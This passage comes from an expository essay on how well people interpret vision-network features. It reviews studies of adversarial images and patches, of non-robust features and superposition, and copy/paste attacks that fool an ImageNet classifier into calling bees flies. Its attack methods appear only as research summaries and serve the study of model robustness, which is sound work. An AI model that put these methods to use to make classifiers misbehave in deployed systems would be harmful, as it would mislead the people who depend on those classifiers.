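The people who saw no references did better than chance because covering the main object in a photograph often reduces the activation. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less hidden gave the right answer 63% of the time. People who saw synthetic images scored seven or eight percentage points higher than those who saw no references, and only about five points higher than this rule. Two of the researchers took the test and scored at most six points higher than the crowdworkers, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

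Participants also agreed only modestly with each other. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was at most about 0.4, and the people who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another.

This is stronger evidence than the 2020 experiments gave about whether people can interpret features correctly, and it is discouraging. After looking at nine images made to show what a unit responds to, people could locate it in a photograph only slightly better than people who had seen no reference images. Natural reference images were no better, so the difficulty is not limited to synthetic ones. But results varied widely between units. Participants found the task easy for one unit that seemed to respond to something yellow and black. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that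 a square of fixed size may not fit the important part of a picture exactly. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some errors probably came from close calls rather than a false idea of the feature.

### Whether people can pass without understanding the feature

Researchers later used the 2020 task to compare networks, assuming that higher accuracy meant more interpretable units. A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the 2026 study of large vision models, shows that people can score above chance on this task with almost no information about what activates the unit.

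The participants could work by elimination. If all the images that barely activate a unit show corn, the unit probably does not detect corn, and a participant can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. To measure how much this helps, the researchers kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Someone who relied on understanding the feature should then have had to guess, but 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a grid of small patches), 46 participants chose correctly in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

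The difference between these two figures distorts comparisons. In earlier work on the same task, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look more interpretable. But ViT-B/32 ranks higher when each score is measured from that model's own baseline.

Participants in the 2020 study probably also relied partly on elimination, since three of them stressed how important the weakly activating images were to their decisions. But elimination cannot explain all of the study's results. Natural references also beat synthetic ones when participants saw only strongly activating images, and even the higher of the two baselines, 60%, is far below 82%. The occlusion experiment avoids this problem because all its references were strongly activating.

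### Asking people for words

In the main experiment of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, researchers asked people to describe features from six vision transformers. Two had been trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of data and serve as a basis for many tasks. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers instead used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once.

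For each feature, participants saw a synthetic visualization, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

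On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the median scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86, so people could usually find a feature, at least with this much help. Descriptions of features are harder to score. The researchers used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to measure how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. The six models scored between 0.253 and 0.274, on a scale where mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19 and the highest scores are about 0.35. The descriptions were better than chance, but it is hard to say how good they were in absolute terms. The researchers also compared different people's descriptions of the same feature, which were most alike for the larger of the two models trained on labels and least alike for DINOv2, a foundation model.

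DINOv2 also had the lowest score on the clicking task and the second-lowest for how well descriptions matched the images, yet people were more confident about its features than about any other model's. People found the features of all four foundation models harder to locate and describe than those of the label-trained model of the same size. These tasks were easier when a feature was active in a small, definite region of the image, but with only six models, the researchers could not separate the effect of this property from the effects of others that might vary with it.

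These results have two limitations as evidence about machine-generated features. Participants saw the synthetic image together with photographs and heatmaps, so how well they would have done with the synthetic image alone is unknown. CLIP measures whether a description fits the photographs, not whether it names what the model responds to, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct way to check the latter.

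In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict a feature's activity from their own descriptions of it. Sixteen people looked at images that activated a feature from a sparse autoencoder, wrote down what they thought it represented, and then estimated how active it would be in different parts of new images. The study covered only two features, which most participants correctly identified as "branches" and "water". The average correlation between participants' estimates and the true activations was just 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and the results varied a good deal between people.

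The right word was therefore not enough for accurate prediction. "Water", for example, does not specify whether the feature responds to ripples, reflections or the colour blue. Seven of the sixteen participants recognised all or nearly all of the test images that did not activate the feature, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. With two features and sixteen people this is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between describing a feature roughly and describing it precisely enough to test.

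The same paper includes an automated version in which a language model writes the description and then uses it to predict activations, working from captions of small parts of each image. It did better than the average participant on both features, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88. But across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues caution that poor captions could partly explain these low correlations. They also found that the language model's score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, so a good result on those measures is little evidence that people can describe the features.

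None of these studies tested features made to cause errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which crowdworkers try to identify a planted trigger from synthesised images.

### Guessing the labels of adversarial images

Some evidence suggests that people understand adversarial images better than this implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reviews findings that people can guess which label a network gave to an image that looks meaningless. The main source is *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which reports eight experiments.

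In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern they saw the network's label and a random label from the other patterns, and tried to "think like a machine" and pick the one the network had chosen. They succeeded 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Random labels can be easy to reject, so in the next experiment the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it had labelled "bagel". People still favoured the network's first choice for 71% of the images. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, where chance would give about 10%. Another experiment used eight images that resembled television static. Participants saw a label with photographs of the object and picked the static image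 that matched it best. They did better than chance for all eight images.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between participants and between images. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, based on superficial properties such as colour and made easier by the short list of possible answers. Five further experiments varied the images, the possible answers and the method of attack. Controlling for these factors reduced agreement to nearly chance. People seldom chose the network's label even for images that several networks had confidently given the same label, especially when other labels on the list also fitted the image's superficial appearance.

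People can probably use crude resemblances when the alternatives allow it, which would explain how the two sets of results are compatible. This counts against the view that adversarial images are always completely unfamiliar to people. For example, one of the patterns labelled "baseball" has rows of red lines like the stitching on a ball, and the network may well respond to those lines.

But guessing a label is a different task from describing a feature. The experimenters supplied the words, and participants only had to match them to pictures. The researcher already knows the label, since it is the network's output, but not what in the image produces that output. Even a person who correctly guesses "bagel" may not know whether the network responded to the colour, the curve or a fine texture on the surface. The difference is even clearer with the disguised patches in the earlier work by Casper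 and colleagues, because the optimisation favoured patches that did not resemble the target. Someone who described such a patch well would have little reason to guess its label.

### Whether an explanation needs words

Casper remarks that even "this fools the network" is a kind of interpretation, and the remark applies to features that nobody can describe. Such a feature can show that two networks share a weakness. As Buckner recounts, researchers were surprised to find that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and the others may even give the same wrong label. Engineers can also use such images in adversarial training without describing them.

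These are good reasons to collect features that people can't describe, but an explanation also has to predict other failures, and people usually make such predictions from a description.

People can also convey a feature by showing examples of it. Someone who cannot name a texture somewhere between bark and wet sand could give a colleague a dozen examples. If the colleague can then pick out which new photographs will fool the network, the examples have served the purpose of a description. Participants in Laina and colleagues' study learned groups from examples in this way. Examples are less useful than a phrase because different people may see different patterns in them and they are harder to search with, but people can still use them to make testable predictions.

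Fine noise is harder to describe, since people may be unable to learn it even from examples. A second network might learn to detect it and so predict the first network's mistakes. People could then predict failures reliably without understanding what the failures have in common. Buckner asks whether science could accept this kind of knowledge. He starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Goodman asked why finding green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that all are grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner points out that this does not guarantee that human categories are the best ones for prediction, and networks may have found others that predict well but that people cannot perceive.

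If so, he argues, explanations that use those features would be unlikely to give people the feeling of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to an explanation. He leaves open whether science should rely on the features, which he thinks depends on working out which are real and which are artefacts of the networks. For the narrower task of explaining a classifier's mistakes, prediction matters more than the feeling of understanding. A detector that correctly flags the photographs a classifier will get wrong is useful even if nobody understands it. But the detector is a second network, and someone would have to explain its failures too.

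## What hidden motifs could be

A hidden motif is any property of a feature that affects the network's output but is missing from a person's interpretation of it, so the same property can be hidden from one person and known to another. Suppose the bee patch works partly because each ball has a glossy highlight. The highlight is a hidden motif for someone who interprets the patch as "coloured balls", but not for someone who interprets it as "shiny coloured balls", because that hypothesis includes the highlight.

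Some hidden motifs are invisible, such as a change in pixel values too slight for the eye to see. Others are visible but overlooked, as an edge, a colour or a texture might be. The crane-like patch with "pufferfish" as its target may have contained an overlooked motif. People can include an overlooked motif in their interpretation once somebody points it out, but they can't do so with an invisible one, at least not by looking harder.

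A reading can be partly right even if the patch contains a hidden motif. Suppose the patch raises the classifier's average confidence in "fly" by 0.6, and balls without highlights raise it by 0.2. The balls then account for a third of the effect. The highlights may produce the rest on their own, or they may work only on something round, in which case neither the balls nor the highlights alone explain the failure.

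Researchers have proposed several explanations of what networks respond to in images that people find meaningless. Nearly all the evidence for these explanations comes from tiny perturbations of whole photographs, which are designed to be invisible to people. An optimiser making a patch can change pixels by any amount, so it can use visible patterns as well as invisible ones, and results about perturbations may not carry over to patches unchanged.

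### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

One account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who argue that perturbations can contain real information about the target class. They use "feature" for any measurement of an image, that is, a function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns a number. One such function might measure how furry the image is. They consider two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and scale each function so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. A feature is useful if, for some positive number ρ,

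$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if, for some positive number γ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the researcher allows, usually ones too small for people to notice. "Inf" means the lowest value any allowed change can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is 0, so the worst allowed changes reverse its relation to the label.

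For example, suppose a faint texture measures 1 on every fly and −1 on every bee, and an invisible change to the image can shift the measurement by 1.5. An attacker can lower a fly's score to −0.5 and raise a bee's to 0.5, so that the texture indicates the wrong insect. If a measurement of wing shape gives the same original scores but an invisible change can shift it by only 0.2, it still indicates the right insect after the attack. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two measurements, since both help the network get the right answer. People distinguish between them by deciding which changes count as small.

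The researchers tested whether a network can learn anything from non-robust features alone. They started with a standard classifier trained on ordinary photographs. For each training photograph, they chose a new class and perturbed the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They then gave the picture the new label, so one that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

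They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog became a cat, for example. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet cut down to nine broad classes.

| What the new network learned from | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
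| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network's training pictures look mislabelled to a person, because only the perturbation connects each one with its new class. If the perturbations were quirks of the first classifier, the second network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary photographs, which do not contain them. It did far better than the roughly 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so ordinary photographs of cats must contain something like the patterns that led the first classifier to label a picture "cat".

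Gabriel Goh, another researcher, suggested that the perturbations might add a faint trace of the target's robust features, which the new network could then learn. He found that this could produce a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels. The fixed rule guards against this because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that relies on a dog's visible shape will call dogs "cats" in the test. Visible features therefore lower the network's score, and it reached 43.7% accuracy despite them.

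Goh also pointed out a gap in the definitions. If someone adds a useless, fragile measurement to a useful, robust one, the sum can qualify as a useful, non-robust feature even though its fragile part has nothing to do with the class. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but reply that their experiment rules this out as an explanation of the results, because a network that learned from perturbations of a useless measurement would not have classified ordinary photographs correctly.

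"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. It adds that priors meant to make explanations readable hide patterns the network uses. Its experiments establish only that patterns people cannot see are enough for a good deal of accuracy, and that standard networks learn them even when visible patterns are available. They do not show that every mistake depends on such patterns. For example, a patch with large, bright balls may still cause a mistake mainly because of the balls.

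Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that these patterns are generally useful. They point out that a meaningless mark can predict a label if someone has planted it in the training pictures, and argue that truly useful features should also help under other kinds of training. To test this, they made one set of pictures that preserved only the features of an adversarially trained classifier and another that preserved only those of a standard classifier. They trained networks on each set in three ways that use no labels: recognising altered copies of the same picture, filling in covered parts, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

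On CIFAR-10, the worst score across all the training methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. For training with labels alone, Li and colleagues cite scores of 0.854 and 0.823 from the earlier paper, where the two kinds of feature look almost equally good. They also found that adversarial examples made for a network trained one way rarely fooled networks trained another way. They call non-robust features shortcuts, each tied to a way of training.

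This is good evidence that the patterns aren't general knowledge about cats and dogs, but weaker evidence that they aren't hidden motifs. The researchers extracted the features from classifiers trained with labels, so we would expect them to suit that kind of training best, and networks trained in other ways may have fragile features of their own. The classifier that mistakes a bee for a fly also learned from labels, so a shortcut that only such classifiers learn could still cause its mistake.

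### Fragile parts of readable patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that readable and fragile patterns, which this discussion has so far treated as separate, are often entangled. A network might recognise a dog partly by the texture of its nose, which an attacker can disturb with a tiny change. The texture means nothing to a person on its own, but it belongs to a pattern that people recognise easily. They contrast this with a fragile pattern unrelated to the animal, such as an accident of how the pictures were collected.

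They tested the idea by training networks on one kind of feature and then showing them pictures that contained the other. The training pictures were perturbed and relabelled, as in the relabelling experiment, so that only non-robust features were useful. To make each test picture, they started with a random photograph and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same internal activations as a chosen test photograph. The adjusted picture kept the chosen photograph's label, and in principle only robust features connected it to that label.

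The networks scored above chance on these pictures, which they should not have done if fragile features had nothing to do with readable ones. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random new labels scored between 21% and 23%. Those trained with the fixed rule scored between 11% and 14%, even though visible features lowered their scores. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the scores were 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with the fixed rule.

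These scores are low, and the one or two points above chance in some of the CIFAR-10 tests are weak evidence. The test pictures may also still contain some non-robust features, because nobody can check that all of them are gone. The ImageNet scores are stronger evidence, since without entanglement the fixed rule should have pushed accuracy below chance, but it stayed at about twice chance. At least some non-robust features seem to be parts of patterns people can recognise, though the experiment does not measure how many.

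When a hidden motif usually appears with the readable part, the two need not be competing explanations of the failure. Suppose the classifier responds to the dark rim around each coloured ball. The rim is a hidden motif because the reading "coloured balls" leaves it out, yet most pictures of balls would contain one. The reading is better described as too coarse than as true or false, since someone relying on it would correctly predict that billiard balls fool the network but wrongly predict that flat coloured discs without rims do too.

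### Interference between overlapping directions

Another account of hidden motifs starts from how networks store features. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The last step of a classifier already makes some overlap likely. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that one common ImageNet network computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers.

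The cost is interference, meaning that one feature can partly activate another. If feature *i* has direction **v**<sub>i</sub>, of length 1, and is present with strength *a*<sub>i</sub>, then the network's reading of feature *j* is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h}=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

where **h** is the vector of activations. The first term is the true strength of feature *j*, and the sum is interference from the others.

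A network layer with two units might store "fly's wing" as the direction (1, 0) and "striped texture" as (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A picture with the stripes at strength 1 and no wing produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), so the wing signal is 0.6. The network can filter out this false signal by ignoring any wing signal below 0.7.

A third feature, "speckled texture", could be stored as (0.6, −0.8). It also overlaps with the wing by 0.6 and stays below the threshold by itself. But a picture with both stripes and speckles produces (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0), so the network registers a wing at strength 1.2, more than it would for a real wing of strength 1. If stripes and speckles rarely occur together in photographs, storing the features this way causes few errors. An optimiser can still find the combination because it follows the gradient of the wing signal,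 whatever the picture looks like.

With hundreds of features, the attack can be much fainter. Fifty features that each overlap with the wing by 0.1, each present at strength 0.2, add 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the wing signal. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this is why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The attack slightly raises many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the one the attacker wants. If that is right, a complete reading would be a long list of unrelated patterns, none of which would resemble a fly.

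Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarely present, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. When they used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, superposition fell. Some of the robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that how features overlap matters, as well as how much.

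Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders and took poor reconstruction as a sign of more superposition. The autoencoders were better at reconstructing the activations of more robust classifiers. In the last stage, photographs altered by a strong attack also activated about 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for the originals, though a weaker attack barely changed the number (128). This is what one would expect from interference, but activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

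In later experiments, Stevinson and colleagues made sharper predictions. In their toy task, each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the right answer after any perturbation and check whether the network made a mistake or the right answer changed. They used the directions that a trained network had stored to predict the most effective small perturbation. Then they ran an ordinary gradient attack and compared its perturbation with the predicted one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes stored in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes without overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial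 examples.

They also trained vision transformers on photographs and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as expected from the overlaps between the stored classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects, excluding the source and target classes, was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions.

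The theory predicts this drop, but the drop also limits what the theory explains. The network with two dimensions classified only 59% of photographs correctly, compared with 89% for the one with ten, so the strongest result comes from a severely constrained classifier. The researchers found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they raised a training penalty that shrinks the network's weights. The number of effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They measured overlaps only at the output, so interference in earlier layers could be stronger or weaker.

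The two accounts are compatible, since non-robust features are patterns in the data and interference comes from how a network stores them. Elimadi (2026) tries to connect them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same kind of toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he called non-robust. After adversarial training, the network represented only the 30 strong features at all four settings he tried. With ordinary training, it represented all 100 at two of those settings. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops its non-robust features and has fewer left to store.

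Elimadi's setup nearly guarantees this result. With the strengths he chose, a typical attack is roughly 1 in size, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack can therefore easily erase or imitate weak features, so keeping them does little to help a network trained under attack. The task also has no classes, so "non-robust" can't mean what it does in the relabelling experiment, where the features predict a label. Elimadi describes his version as an approximation. The connection is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a real classifier.

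### Faults peculiar to one set of weights

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training pictures end up with different weights. Some adversarial examples may exploit accidents in one network's weights. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these examples "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to separate them from examples that use non-robust features.

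They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' outputs. The average network is written *f̃* below. They assume that the copies learn much the same features from the data but do not share one another's accidents. For an original image *x*<sub>src</sub> and its adversarial version *x*<sub>adv</sub>, they compute

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

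The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs change as much as they would between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly change, so the attack works only on the network it was made for.

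The scores depended strongly on how much the attacker could change each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 255. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, the ones most likely to be bugs.

| Largest change per pixel | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
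| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

Very weak attacks on a standard network often exploit bugs. Once the attacker can change pixels by 8, almost every successful attack uses something the copies also respond to. The same shift happens in adversarially trained networks, but at much larger pixel changes.

To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment. With ordinary adversarial examples, they got results similar to the original ones, 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule. They then used Preetum Nakkiran's method for making adversarial examples that fool one network but not its copies. Networks trained on those examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. The contrast supports the claim that some perturbations carry information about the target class while others carry almost none.

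The bugs were also fragile. When the researchers applied the slight random crops, rotations, flips and colour shifts they had used in training, ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Those made to fool a single network kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to classifying them correctly.

Faults of this kind seem to matter less for patches than for faint perturbations. The optimiser rotates a patch at random while making it, so a fault that vanishes when the picture is rotated slightly can't contribute much. A patch also changes its pixels by far more than 8. This is an inference, though, since Crawford and colleagues did not study patches, and a network may have accidental faults that survive rotation and larger pixel changes.

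The measure also clarifies an earlier disagreement. When researchers train an ordinary network on pictures that supposedly contain only robust features, it is much less robust than the network that supplied those features. At a change of 8 per pixel, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy under attack for the ordinary network and 61.6% for the other. Li and colleagues took such gaps to mean that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. But few of the successful attacks on the ordinary network looked like bugs (9.6% scored below 0.10). The network had apparently learned fragile features from pictures meant to have none. Entanglement would lead us to expect this, because a picture of a dog's face cannot easily leave out the fine texture of the nose.

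Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and non-robust features probably lie on a continuum, so the cut-off of 0.10 is only a convenient choice. The method also relies on copies learning similar features, which may not happen for designs whose results vary a lot between training runs.

### Real properties or artefacts

If several networks respond to a pattern that people cannot see, the pattern could be a real property of flies or a by-product of the way the networks process images. Buckner argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out the second possibility, which he calls an artefact. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light is coming from, so it isn't noise, but the lens produces it and nothing in the scene has that shape.

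He takes another example from signal processing. Adding up smooth waves to approximate a sudden jump in a signal always produces an overshoot next to the jump. The overshoot helps someone locate the jump but misleads them about the signal's height there. Whether it counts as an artefact depends on what the person wants to know.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts may explain why a mating display succeeds. A network's fragile features could be real patterns like these contrasts, or artefacts like the lens flare.

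Buckner suggests comparing the results of very different methods, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Li and colleagues in effect did this when they varied the training method, and non-robust features did poorly. The copies that Crawford and colleagues trained provide a weaker check, because they share a design and a training procedure and so could share an artefact. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, for example, interference results from how the networks store information, so it is plausibly an artefact, yet networks trained on similarly structured data can develop the same interference.

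He also suggests asking whether people can use the pattern to control the thing they are studying. The answer depends on what that thing is. Changing a faint texture in a photograph of a bee will not change the bee, so the texture may be useless to an entomologist. But if changing the texture changes the classifier's answer, the texture is a cause of that answer. An artefact can therefore be the correct explanation of a network's failure. Whether the pattern is real or an artefact matters more for predicting where else the failure will occur.

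### What each account predicts

The accounts have different implications for whether a hidden motif will fool other networks and whether it will appear in unaltered photographs.

| Kind of hidden motif | Effect on other networks | Presence in natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust feature | Strong if they learned from similar data in a similar way | Common in pictures of the target class, but invisible |
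| Fragile part of a readable pattern | Strong if they rely on the same part | Common wherever an object has that part |
| Interference | Strong only if they store features in a similar arrangement | Rare, because it needs unusual combinations |
| Fault in one set of weights | Little or none | Probably very rare |

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled standard networks of that design, as we would expect if the networks share non-robust features.

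Some evidence for entanglement comes from attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. These attacks seldom carry over between standard networks, but Springer and colleagues found that they carried over far better when made on a network with slight adversarial training. They think that standard networks use different fragile details of the same readable pattern, while slightly robust networks learn more of what all of them have in common. For example, one standard network might use a dog's nose and another its fur.

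Interference can make attacks transfer between networks at almost any rate. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, networks trained on unrelated inputs arranged their features differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring and inputs for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

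The evidence about natural images is weaker. In the relabelling experiment, networks that learned from perturbations could classify ordinary photographs, which shows that these photographs contain non-robust features. But those features normally occur in pictures of their own class, where they help the network classify correctly. To cause the predicted failure, a fly's invisible pattern would have to appear in a photograph of a bee, and nobody has counted how often that happens. Interference should be harmless in most photographs, because overlapping directions work well for a network only if the features they represent rarely appear together.

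Testing whether a patch fools other networks cannot by itself confirm an interpretation of the patch. If the bee patch fools only the network it was made for, a fault in that network's weights becomes more likely, although that network may also be the only one misled by coloured balls. If the patch fools ten networks, an accident in one of them is no longer a good explanation, but all ten may be responding to the balls, or to a fine texture on the balls that they learned from the same photographs. To find out which, researchers would have to change the balls and the texture separately.

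## Testing a reading by pasting in natural objects

Anyone who thinks that coloured balls make the network mistake a bee for a fly can test this by pasting a picture of a natural object with round, coloured parts, such as a traffic light, into photographs of bees. They then record whether the network classifies the bees as flies. The traffic light has round, coloured parts, but no optimiser has adjusted its pixels. If the network still makes the mistake, the cause cannot be a texture that only an optimiser would produce.

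This is a copy/paste test. Casper and colleagues (2021) call it a copy/paste attack because the pasted picture also fools the network. They paste only natural objects, which is stricter than allowing drawings of coloured discs, and they value such attacks because the attacks suggest combinations of real objects that would cause a mistake. A successful test therefore partly answers the objection that synthesised features reveal only unnatural failures, though a traffic light floating in front of a flower is still an odd picture.

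### What the test can establish

If the balls cause the mistake, the traffic light should raise the network's confidence in "fly", though perhaps by less than the patch does. If a fine texture on the balls causes it, the traffic light should raise that confidence no more than any other picture pasted in the same place. The patch should work under either hypothesis, so only the traffic light can distinguish between them.

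A pass supports the reading to the extent that a pass would be unlikely if the reading were wrong, and this depends on how many pictures the researcher tries. Suppose that under a wrong reading each picture still has a chance *q* of passing by accident. If the researcher tries *n* pictures and the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 5%, a single picture passes by accident 5% of the time, but a set of ten contains at least one accidental pass about 40% of the time. With 300 pictures, at least one accidental pass is practically certain.

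The test is also better evidence about the network than about the patch. A network might have two separate weaknesses, one for coloured balls and one for a fine texture, and a patch that shows balls might work entirely through the texture. The traffic light would still pass the test, and "coloured balls make a bee look like a fly to this network" would be true, even though the balls did nothing in the patch that suggested the idea. That reading would correctly predict the network's failures, but finding out why this particular patch works requires a different test, one that alters the patch itself.

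### The bee and the traffic light

The 2021 team generated features meant to make the network classify any photograph of a bee as a fly. They used their patch, region and generalized patch attacks, but left out the terms that disguise the target. They then searched the results by eye for anything resembling a natural object. The coloured circles looked to them like a traffic light, so they pasted one into photographs of bees.

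In the paper's opening example, a ResNet50 classifier was 55% confident that a picture showed a bee. With a traffic light pasted in, it was 97% confident that the picture showed a fly, though there was no fly in it. "Traffic light" is one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the network could have correctly named the pasted object.

This is the team's most striking case, and they chose what to display. For each successful attack, they allowed themselves to try ten natural pictures. Of 50 photographs of the source class from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept out of training, they show the six in which the network's confidence in the target class rose most. A draft from January 2022, *One Thing to Fool them All* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2022), gives the average confidence over the six photographs shown for each attack.

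| Source class → target class | Suggested cause | Before pasting | After pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee → fly | Traffic light | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Indian elephant → African elephant | Blue colouring | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Pufferfish → lionfish | Butterfly wings | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Before the pasting, the network already gave "fly" an average probability of 30% for these bees, so some of them were already close to being misclassified. The pufferfish result is in one way more impressive, because the network had given "lionfish" very little probability beforehand.

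The averages for all 50 photographs could be much lower than those for the six best cases. For the bees, confidence in "fly" rose by an average of 0.57 in the six best cases. If the other 44 photographs did not change, the average rise over all 50 would be only 0.07. The example shows that a traffic light can cause this mistake in some photographs of bees, but not how often it does. The authors describe the evaluation as a proof of concept, which seems fair, and call for a more rigorous one.

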